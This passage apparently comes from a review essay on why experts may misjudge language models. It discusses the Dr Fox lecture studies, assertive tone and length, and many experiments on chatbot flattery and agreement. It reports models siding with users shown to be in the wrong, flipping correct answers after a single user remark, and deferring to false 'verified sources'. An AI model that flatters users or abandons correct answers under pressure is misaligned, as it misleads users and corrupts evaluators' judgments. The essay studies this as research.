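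Some of Peer and Babad's participants already knew enough game theory to notice that the content was meaningless. They said so in conversation, although they still found Dr Fox engaging and entertaining. This evidence is informal, but it comes closer than anything in the original experiment to testing whether expertise protects a judge from being misled by fluent delivery.

### Lively and flat versions of the same lecture

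Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, improved on the original experiment, which Ware had helped to run. They hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with anecdotes and circular discussion filling the gaps. The actor delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once flatly. Ware and Williams randomly assigned students to watch one lecture, rate it and take a 26-question test, and analysed the results of 207 students.

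| Points covered | Rating, lively | Rating, flat | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, cutting the content from 26 points to 4 lowered the average rating by 14 rating points. When the delivery was lively, the same cut lowered the rating by only 4, which could be due to chance in groups of about 35 students. The real drop could have been as large as about ten rating points, so the students may still have been somewhat sensitive to content, but the lively delivery clearly hid much of the difference.

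The students who saw the lively lectures also did better on the test. Those who watched the lively lecture with almost no content scored 9.5 on average, the same as those who watched the full lecture delivered flatly. Liveliness may have helped them learn, or just made them try harder on the test. Either way, it is reasonable to reward liveliness in a teacher, but it was no evidence of what the lecturer understood, because the same actor was reading from a script every time.

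Strømsø describes a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 experiments of this type, which found that enthusiasm had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content. Also in 1982, Marsh and Ware reanalysed the early experiments by splitting the overall rating into its parts. Enthusiasm mainly affected students' ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content affected their ratings of his knowledge. Among students who knew beforehand that they would be paid for correct test answers, only content had an effect.

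These results suggest that delivery misleads people most when they give a general impression and have no particular reason to pay attention. So a hydrologist may be more easily misled when asking "was that a good conversation?" than when asking "which of those claims about groundwater were right?" But more specific questions don't always help. In a 1979 experiment that Strømsø also reviews, students gave separate ratings, and enthusiasm still raised all of them.

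### Specialists who rated rewritten research

The participants in these lecture experiments were mostly students, but Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, tested specialists. He rewrote the concluding sections of four management journal papers to make them easier to read, cutting unnecessary words, shortening sentences and replacing difficult words. He also wrote a more difficult version of two of the sections. He tried to leave the content unchanged. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had published in refereed journals, then rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Each saw one version of each passage, with author and journal names removed.

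The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals about 4.1. Readers who knew the field rated the research lower because it was written more simply. Their preference was the opposite of one for smooth prose, but they made the same mistake of letting the writing affect their judgment of the work. A chat model can produce dense technical prose as easily as simple prose, so favoring difficult writing is no safer than favoring clear writing.

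Armstrong rightly called the support for his hypothesis modest. One passage, whose rating fell from 4.6 to 2.9, accounted for much of the gap, while another's rating hardly changed. The professors rated the difficult versions slightly lower than the originals, so they were not simply impressed by whatever was hardest to read. They may have disliked the easy versions because those were far simpler than anything in the journals and no longer sounded like research.

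The professors also had little else to judge by, since a referee can't check the data or the method from a concluding section. On average, they reported only moderate confidence in their ratings. The experiment therefore shows that style can influence specialists when they can't check the substance, but not whether it does when they can.

### Assertive answers from language models

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this question with language models. They first examined what people reward when they give an answer a single score for quality. One group of online crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts, most of them written by language models, were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, none of which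 required much specialist knowledge.

Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A text could therefore contain a false statement and still score well, as long as it did what the user asked.

The crowdworkers also found it hard to judge one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that the model had written for a different request. The instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole response, which then affects their other answers. If so, a good first impression could lead people to miss errors.

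In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' tone by adding hidden instructions to the input. One instruction was to answer authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more were to use complex language and to use words suitable for a child. The models produced 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the outputs' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded.

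The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made, so counting the errors that the crowdworkers reported was not enough. The three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

When the model was instructed to be cautious, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A model that hedges may therefore look less competent to a lay reader even when it is more accurate. Complex language did not have the same effect on the number of factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

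Assertiveness correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply come across as more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias because it accounts for the actual errors.

Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own annotations, and acknowledge that these weren't strictly unbiased. They were careful readers who knew what the experiment was about, but they weren't specialists in the subjects of the texts. The experiment therefore shows that tone biases lay readers compared with a careful check, but it doesn't measure how much tone biases a specialist, such as a physician reading about medicine. The judges also didn't talk with a model themselves, but read finished responses to someone else's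 request.

One of the models, Llama 2 13B, had been trained on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. This is preliminary evidence, from only one model, that training on human approval can raise approval faster than correctness.

Length can also mislead people who take it as a sign of knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made lay users more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Length was a poor guide to answer quality in *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), where annotators with relevant training compared pairs of long answers against a vetted reference answer. A rule based only on length matched their verdicts on 43% of the English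 comparisons and 53% of the Chinese ones, with ties allowed.

### Specialists who rated answers in their own fields

Peskoff and Stewart (2023), in *Credible Without Credit*, asked ten experts to judge answers about subjects they knew, from toxicology and quantum information to opera and ballroom dancing. Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones. Peskoff and Stewart put all 100 to ChatGPT and to YouChat, a chatbot built for search, and the experts rated the 200 answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Both systems are now very old, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate current models are, but it is still useful evidence about the judges.

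The experts gave the answers an average of 4.5 for coherence, but their accuracy ratings varied much more. They put 111 answers in the top two categories for accuracy, 51 in the middle and 38 in the bottom two. Seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest possible mark. If they had relied on how well the answers read, the accuracy ratings should have been about as uniform as the coherence ratings.

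In their comments, the toxicologist pointed out that ChatGPT had listed the causes of the wrong kind of acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood), and the ballroom expert pointed out that YouChat had described the wrong waltz. ChatGPT also told the radiologist that the American Thyroid Association recommends a needle biopsy for any thyroid nodule larger than a centimetre. The association doesn't recommend this, but most people would have no reason to doubt a claim that names a real organisation and gives an exact size.

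Some of the experts marked answers down for being too confident. The toxicologist gave a 3 to an answer that was definite about something specialists still dispute, while the linguist gave a 5 to one that was "appropriately waffly". Hosking's crowdworkers, by contrast, tended to trust assertive answers and distrust cautious ones. An expert who knows that a question is unsettled can recognise that a hedged answer is correct.

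However, Peskoff and Stewart couldn't count how many mistakes the experts missed, because they didn't plant any errors or have a second specialist check the ratings. The experts may have missed at least one. YouChat cited a specific journal article in an answer that the neuroscientist rated completely accurate, but neither the neuroscientist nor Peskoff and Stewart could find the article, which appears to have been made up.

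Accuracy ratings also tended to be higher for answers that the experts found more coherent and concise. The experts' good impression of the style may have carried over into their accuracy ratings, as Hosking and colleagues saw, or the more accurate answers may really have been clearer. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

The experts also used different standards, so Peskoff and Stewart warn against reading much into the average scores. When the opera expert asked whether Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no and YouChat said yes. The expert gave them 1 and 2 out of 5, so the scores didn't depend only on whether the yes or no was right. The researchers also recruited the ten experts from their personal networks. The experts wrote the questions but, unlike in a real conversation, couldn't follow up on the answers.

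### How far expertise protects a judge

Expertise could help a judge catch more errors overall, or it could make the judge less sensitive to tone, and these two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose lay readers catch 50% of the errors in hesitant answers and 30% in confident ones, while specialists catch 90% and 70%. The specialists are much better judges, but a confident tone lowers both groups' detection rates by 20 percentage points. If a model makes ten errors, a specialist will miss about one when it sounds hesitant and about three when it sounds confident.

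Peskoff and Stewart's experts could clearly catch errors in fluent text. Their study can't show how much tone affected the experts, who never saw the same answer in both a confident and a hesitant version. Armstrong varied the style while trying to hold the content fixed, and style affected his specialists, but he gave them very little content they could check. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of language-model answers, but they tested lay readers, not experts.

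Together, the experiments suggest that expertise protects a judge from being swayed by a confident tone mainly on claims the judge can check from memory. A hydrologist will immediately spot the error in a confident claim that lowering the water table by half a metre raises the salt water by half a metre, because the hydrologist already knows the right answer. But the model might then cite a survey of a particular island and give a figure for how quickly water moves through its limestone. The hydrologist probably doesn't know that figure and probably won't look it up mid-conversation, so a confident tone can influence the verdict more. The case of the neuroscientist and the missing article fits this pattern, although one example can't establish it.

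A good long conversation makes the problem worse because it moves towards the edge of what the expert knows. Experts ask about open questions and neighbouring fields because these are more interesting than textbook material, but they know less about these topics, so the answers are harder for them to check. Checking also takes time. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed around seven minutes for each comparison, even with a reference answer. At that rate, about 17 checks would fill a two-hour session.

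The tone problem may be harder to notice in better models. A specialist soon learns to be suspicious of a chatbot that gets one answer in five badly wrong, as Peskoff and Stewart's experts thought these two did. If a model has been right thirty times in a row, the specialist has some reason to trust it, but its next answer will sound just as confident whether or not it is right.

This evidence lacks an experiment in which physicians, lawyers or scientists judge language-model answers in their own field, with the style varied and the content held fixed. A fairly simple one would be to write forty answers about groundwater, put a known error in half of them, and produce a confident and a hesitant version of each. Each hydrologist would see only one version of any answer. Researchers would need to hold constant the length of the answers and how far they agreed with the judge's own views, since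 either could sway the verdict. They could then count how many more errors the hydrologists missed in the confident versions, and how many more correct answers they rejected in the hesitant ones. If both differences were close to zero, researchers could rule out tone as a major worry for this kind of judge. If they were large, an obvious remedy to try would be rewriting answers in a uniform style before judging.

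## Experiments on flattery and agreement

Rewriting every answer in a uniform style would remove a confident tone and most compliments, but it would not remove agreement with the expert. If a hydrologist remarks that the limestone must matter and the model's answer repeats the claim, the rewritten answer will repeat it too. The hydrologist may then credit the model with good judgement for repeating the hydrologist's own view.

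Praise, agreement and warmth are easy to confuse because a chat model often offers all three at once. Praise is approval of the user, such as "what a perceptive question". Agreement is support for what the user thinks, and can be matter-of-fact. Warmth is a friendly manner, which a model can keep while telling users they are wrong. Researchers have varied each separately. Nearly all their participants were lay people, but most, like the hydrologist, talked with the model themselves and then rated it.

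### Praise, agreement and warmth

People respond to praise from a computer even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still responded more positively than those who received generic feedback.

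People who enjoy praise may also think its source is competent. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass describes another experiment, in which one computer gave people accurate feedback on practice tests and another gave random feedback. The experimenters told participants that the second computer could not evaluate their answers. Participants still considered it as smart as the accurate one.

Praise can also arouse suspicion, especially when it comes with agreement. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, which either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced position, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Shifting towards the user's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and win more trust, but it made the complimentary one seem less authentic and win less trust.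 Someone who hears "you are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective" has more reason to wonder about the chatbot's motives than someone who hears only a sober argument for their own position.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found a similar split when 877 people read and rated other people's conversations with chatbots. Readers tended to think worse of a chatbot when they saw more flattery and eagerness to please, and better of it when they saw more enthusiasm. Uncritical agreement had a mixed relationship with their opinions of the chatbot. The chatbots were agreeing with other people, and the readers had no stake in the views under discussion.

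Warmth seems to matter least. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a chatbot's competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust about four times as much as the same change in warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews earlier results on warmth, which are mixed. In one study, warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but didn't make people more willing to accept it. A friendly manner is therefore a fairly minor worry in itself. But Rehani's readers tended to find the more sycophantic chatbots more empathetic, so outside the laboratory a warm model may often be sycophantic too.

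### How much agreement raises a model's ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on agreement. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. Across more than 11,000 prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

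They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the experiment most like an expert's conversation, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Half talked with a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the other half with a version that disapproved of it. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

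Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, or about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the affirming model. That figure covers trust in the model's integrity and in its capability, and trust in capability is the closest these experiments come to a judgment that a model understands. Half a point could easily decide a borderline case, though it wouldn't make a hopeless model seem impressive. The chats were also short compared with a specialist's two-hour conversation, and models may give in to users more often as a conversation goes on.

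One of the reading experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The warm style didn't raise the quality ratings or change how far participants thought they were in the right. The effects therefore came from the reply's agreement with the participant, and a neutral style did not prevent them.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval in their experiments. They had no neutral condition because they found that people often took a neutral reply as quiet approval. The gap in ratings could therefore arise because participants rated replies higher for agreeing, lower for disagreeing, or both.

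Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer evidence that it is mostly a penalty. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions, and each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, with one version. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The baseline version had no special instructions.

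Naveed and Fain also tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. The objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the baseline version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline on any of these qualities.

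With about 50 people in each group, a modest benefit from extra sycophancy could have gone unnoticed. The baseline model already often agreed with users, siding with their stated views 72% of the time on one test. Participants also discussed policy opinions, not the questions on which the versions differed so much in accuracy, so they weren't ignoring errors in front of them. The result is still a problem for judging models, because a model can lose marks for doing what a knowledgeable colleague would do.

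Other experiments found that the agreeable model had no advantage, or even a disadvantage. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants answered factual questions with the help of either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic, and could check whether its answers were correct. They trusted the sycophantic version less and chose to keep using it less often. People can catch a model agreeing with something false when the question is factual, but they have no correct answer to check against when they ask about a quarrel with a friend.

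In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each novice used two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They kept more of their misconceptions and performed worse with the endorsing chatbot, but they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

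The equal ratings also suggest that a model can disagree with people without being rated lower. The correcting chatbot was polite, with replies along the lines of "great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". Perhaps people penalise a model for contradicting their opinions or conduct, but accept help with a program that visibly doesn't work. A group of 24 is too small to settle this.

### Agreement can look like objectivity

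Judges can try to allow for a bias they know about, but people may not recognize bias in a chatbot that agrees with them, as Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed divisive political questions with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the participant's views and others to question them, according to Hedrih's (2026) summary for the news site PsyPost. Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

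Participants correctly saw a slant in the disagreeing chatbots, which the researchers had instructed to take the other side, but they missed the same slant in chatbots that agreed with them. Cheng's participants made a similar mistake, often describing the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

This asymmetry is a more serious problem for an expert judge than a slightly inflated rating. Suppose a hydrologist is convinced that the salt in a group of wells comes from the sea, when it comes from ancient brine in the rock. One model agrees with the hydrologist, and another argues for brine. The hydrologist may well conclude that the first model weighs evidence fairly and that the second has picked up the prejudices of a rival school. The hydrologist then gives the worse rating to the model that understands the wells better, and believes that doing so defends good science.

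In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the question, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts, rather than the validation, made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. The validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An expert who ignores compliments is therefore guarding against the less important influence. True facts selected to favour the expert's position matter more, and they don't feel like flattery.

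Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic has only a small effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict they had been in. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot's capability and their rating of its objectivity by about a tenth of a standard deviation each (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). It did not reliably make them less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship, though the results don't rule out a small benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. A plainer banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on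 any of the outcomes measured.

Agreement can therefore distort a judge's verdict in two ways. It can raise the judge's opinion of the model, and it can make the judge more confident in their own views on the subject, which they use to mark the model's answers. A warning weakens the first effect a little and may do nothing about the second. Dawkins, for example, knew that chat models flatter and tested for it, but he could not tell from that knowledge alone which of his own views two days of conversation had strengthened.

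### Why a careful reasoner can still go wrong

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that these effects can occur without vanity. They imagine someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but is mistaken about how the chatbot selects its evidence.

This person has seen some initial data, d₀, and on that basis gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). They settle on one hypothesis, h*, with more probable hypotheses being more likely choices, and mention it to the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new piece of data, d₁, and the person updates by Bayes' rule:

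p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, a hypothesis becomes more probable if it made the new data more likely than its rivals did.

If the chatbot ignores h* and draws its data from the real world, this rule leads the person's belief to settle, over many replies, on the hypothesis that best predicts the real data. That will be the true hypothesis if the person has thought of it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its data from p(d | h*), the distribution of data expected if the person's guess were correct. The person doesn't know this and applies the same rule.

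Batista and Griffiths derive two consequences. First, a population of such people learns nothing, because their belief after the reply, averaged over all possible guesses and replies, is exactly p(h | d₀), the same as before it. Second, each individual grows steadily more certain of their own guess, because they keep receiving data that fit it.

The example of the salty wells shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 hydrologists initially think there is a 60% chance that seawater is the cause and a 40% chance that brine is. Sixty tell the model that they suspect seawater, and forty that they suspect brine. Suppose 80% of relevant findings point to seawater if seawater is the cause, and 20% do if brine is. A model that selects findings to suit each hydrologist will give one pointing to seawater to 48 of the sixty and 8 of the forty. Those 56 hydrologists now think seawater is 86% likely, and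 the other 44, who receive findings pointing to brine, think it is 27% likely. The average across the 100 is still 60%.

Suppose one of the sixty hydrologists considers five findings, four pointing to seawater and one to brine. Each seawater finding multiplies the odds of seawater by 4 and the brine finding divides them by 4, so the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 96:1, a probability of about 99%. The hydrologist's arithmetic is correct and includes the contrary finding, but the conversation would have gone the same way if the wells were full of ancient brine.

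All five findings are real, so the hydrologist could look up each one without discovering the fault, which is in how the model chose them. The same mistake then leads the hydrologist to overrate the model, because it seems to have reached the hydrologist's conclusion independently and found good evidence for it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people recruited online, using a well-known number-sequence puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were, and it gave them further sequences that obeyed the rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

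| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a preset random list | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, although the sequence fits the true rule just as well. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one designed to confirm their guesses, and both raised their confidence by a similar amount. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Up to 16% of the random group dropped out, but even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

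The other differences are less certain. The gap between the chatbot that contradicted guesses and the one that confirmed them could be due to chance. Evidence that didn't depend on the participant's guess clearly helped. This matters for an expert because asking a model to argue the opposite case still ties its answer to what the expert has said.

### Evidence that people discount the slant

The Bayesian argument assumes that people take a chatbot's replies at face value. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found signs that many people don't. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, a more sycophantic version or neither, and made their decision.

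The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Participants with opposite leanings still moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when they should have moved further apart if they took those arguments at face value. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat made participants somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic version brought participants with opposite leanings together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chat.

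Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect the slant and correct for it, much as an employer expects every reference letter to be favourable and reads it for the details. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than the others did, which is consistent with people learning this correction through practice. Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests a limit to how much agreement people want.

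This result is compatible with the Bayesian argument. A finding that suits the hydrologist should barely change their mind if they know that the model selects findings to suit the listener, but it will if they think the model selects impartially. The outcome depends on how accurately the user judges the model's bias towards their views. A specialist who has used one model every day for a year may have a fair idea of that bias, but people want an expert's verdict when a model is new and the specialist does not yet have that experience.

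Conlon and Schwardmann also measured decisions, whereas Cheng and Rathje measured what people thought of the model. People could correct for the adviser's slant when dividing money and still think too highly of the adviser.

### Are experts better protected?

None of these experiments compares specialists with novices on the specialists' own subject. Bo and colleagues chose novices because novices are prone to misconceptions, and Conlon and Schwardmann's weekly users had experience with AI rather than expertise in the decisions they were making. Most of what we know about experts and agreement comes from older research on how scientists judge one another's work.

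Koehler (1993), discussed in MacCoun's (1998) review of bias in the interpretation of research, gave research reports to advanced graduate students in the sciences and, in a second study, to practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged reports that agreed with their beliefs to be of higher quality. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. In both studies, it was larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Whether a model understands a subject such as groundwater is also a very broad judgement.

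In an earlier experiment, Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), 75 journal reviewers assessed manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective, and they agreed poorly with one another. Scientific training evidently doesn't remove this bias, which also appears in lay people. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 participants rated a study's methods more highly when its outcome matched their prior beliefs.

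Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to test a likely explanation, that people take arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise the ones they don't. This would weaken the main protection that expertise offers. A hydrologist can catch a false claim about groundwater only by checking it, and has little reason to check a claim that supports their own theory.

Some of this bias is reasonable. A hydrologist who reads that fresh water is heavier than salt water should doubt the source. Koehler considered whether Bayesian reasoning could justify the scientists' ratings and concluded that it might. Someone with good grounds for a belief has good grounds for doubting evidence against it. Experts usually have better grounds than other people, so they are often right to mark down a model that contradicts them.

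Experts are also best able to notice when a model agrees with a claim they know is false. In *Flattering to Deceive*, sycophancy reduced participants' trust in the model when they could check the facts. A specialist can check many facts from memory.

This defence works for settled facts but fails on disputed questions, where an expert has a position. A novice has no view on whether the salt comes from the sea or from old brine, so a model has nothing to agree with. The hydrologist may have defended one answer for twenty years, and will probably reveal it within a few minutes through their questions and vocabulary. Koehler's results suggest that the problem grows with the strength of the expert's view. A second expert with the opposite view would help expose it, since a model can't agree with both without contradicting itself.

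Before publishing their study, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict its result. 82% wrongly expected AI advice to push people's choices further apart, and senior researchers did no better than junior ones. If those who were wrong had discussed the question with a sycophantic model, it would have agreed with them and offered plausible reasons, and they might well have judged that it understood the subject.

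Experts are rarely wrong about settled facts, so a conversation about them seldom shows whether a model understands the subject or just agrees. Suppose a hydrologist makes 50 factual statements in two hours and 49 are correct. A model that understands groundwater and a model that agrees with everything will both agree with those 49. They will differ only on the false statement, and because the hydrologist believes it, the model that objects will seem mistaken.

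## Tests of how models change over a long conversation

A model's tendency to agree varies with the wording of each question and often grows as a conversation goes on. After two hours, the hydrologist is therefore judging replies that their own messages have helped to shape. Researchers have measured these changes mostly without people, using one program to play the user and another to score the model's replies. No specialist took part in or judged any of the model conversations described below.

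### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof the right number of times, even when strangers asked them. In 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and correctly found none, because von Osten sincerely believed Hans could do arithmetic.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions and what Hans could see, as he described in *Clever Hans* (1911). When the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner, Hans nearly always failed. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then raised their heads very slightly when the tapping reached the right number. Hans stopped when he saw their heads rise. The questioners didn't know they were making this movement, and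 Pfungst found it hard to suppress even after he knew about it.

The questioner's knowledge of the subject spoiled the test, because only a questioner who knew the answer could give it away. A hydrologist who asks "surely the limestone matters here?" similarly hints at the answer through the wording of the question. This is one way Sejnowski's mirror effect could arise.

The comparison with Hans fails in three ways. Hans could not do arithmetic, whereas a current model will still answer many questions correctly without hints. A model can also object to a hint, which Hans could not. Finally, the hydrologist's hints are written down, so anyone can reread the transcript and see who first mentioned limestone. Nobody could go back and check how von Osten had held his head.

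### How much one remark can move an answer

Yao, Parihar and their co-authors measured the pull of a single hint. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a remark in favour of one option, and read off the probability the model gave to each option. They defined two quantities:

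gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the remark − gap after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives seawater an 80% chance of being the source of the salt, and ancient brine 10%. The gap, in natural logarithms, is log(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1, so a remark in favour of brine with a push of 2.5 will change the answer. If the model had started at 98% and 0.5%, the gap would have been about 5.3, and the same remark would have left seawater well ahead. The hydrologist would see one model change its answer and the other keep it, although the remark had shifted both by the same amount.

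In the experiments, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between questions a model was sure of and questions it wasn't, but the gap was several times larger on the questions it was sure of. So a model that resists hints about textbook hydrology may just be very sure of textbook hydrology. It could still follow the hydrologist on the unsettled questions that specialists prefer to discuss.

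Remarks had an effect even when they expressed no opinion. Pointing out that B was one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of reporting that a professor who specialised in the topic had said the answer was B. If this carries over to open conversation, a hydrologist who mentions limestone neutrally makes the model more likely to mention it in its answer.

Timing mattered even more. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, chat-trained models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one suggested in 12% to 52% of cases. When it came after the model's answer, they switched in 61% to 100%. Some models changed their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration. Most of these models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues looked only at which letter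 the model chose, so the exact rates may not apply to a leading model that reasons before it replies.

Experts also cite authorities and their own expertise. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) added a wrong answer to trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly. When a note attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source", seven of the eight abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro became no more likely to give the wrong answer in either case.

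Kumar and Chopra also found that deference to users and deference to sources were partly separate inside three of the models. When they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement, agreement with wrong sources fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while agreement with wrong users changed much less. A hydrologist might therefore find that a model contradicts "I think it's the sea" but still wrongly agrees with "the 2014 survey showed it's the sea".

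Changing one word in a question can change a model's answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only yes or no. In one wording, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 percentage points more agreement on average than the same sentence ending in "right?", and 103 of the 106 models showed a difference in that direction. Part of the gap could come from a difference in meaning, since either name might be the better one. But the gap was still 21 points when Parikh asked "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which leaves less room for that reading.

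Many newer models agreed less when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral. But the same models agreed more when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question. That statement raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A specialist who asks a model a question ending in "right?" and gets a no could easily conclude that it resists leading questions in general. Dawkins's test for flattery used only one wording, and another might have given a different result. The choices in Parikh's test had no correct answer, so the results show how wording changes agreement, not how often it makes a model wrong.

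### Pressure over many turns

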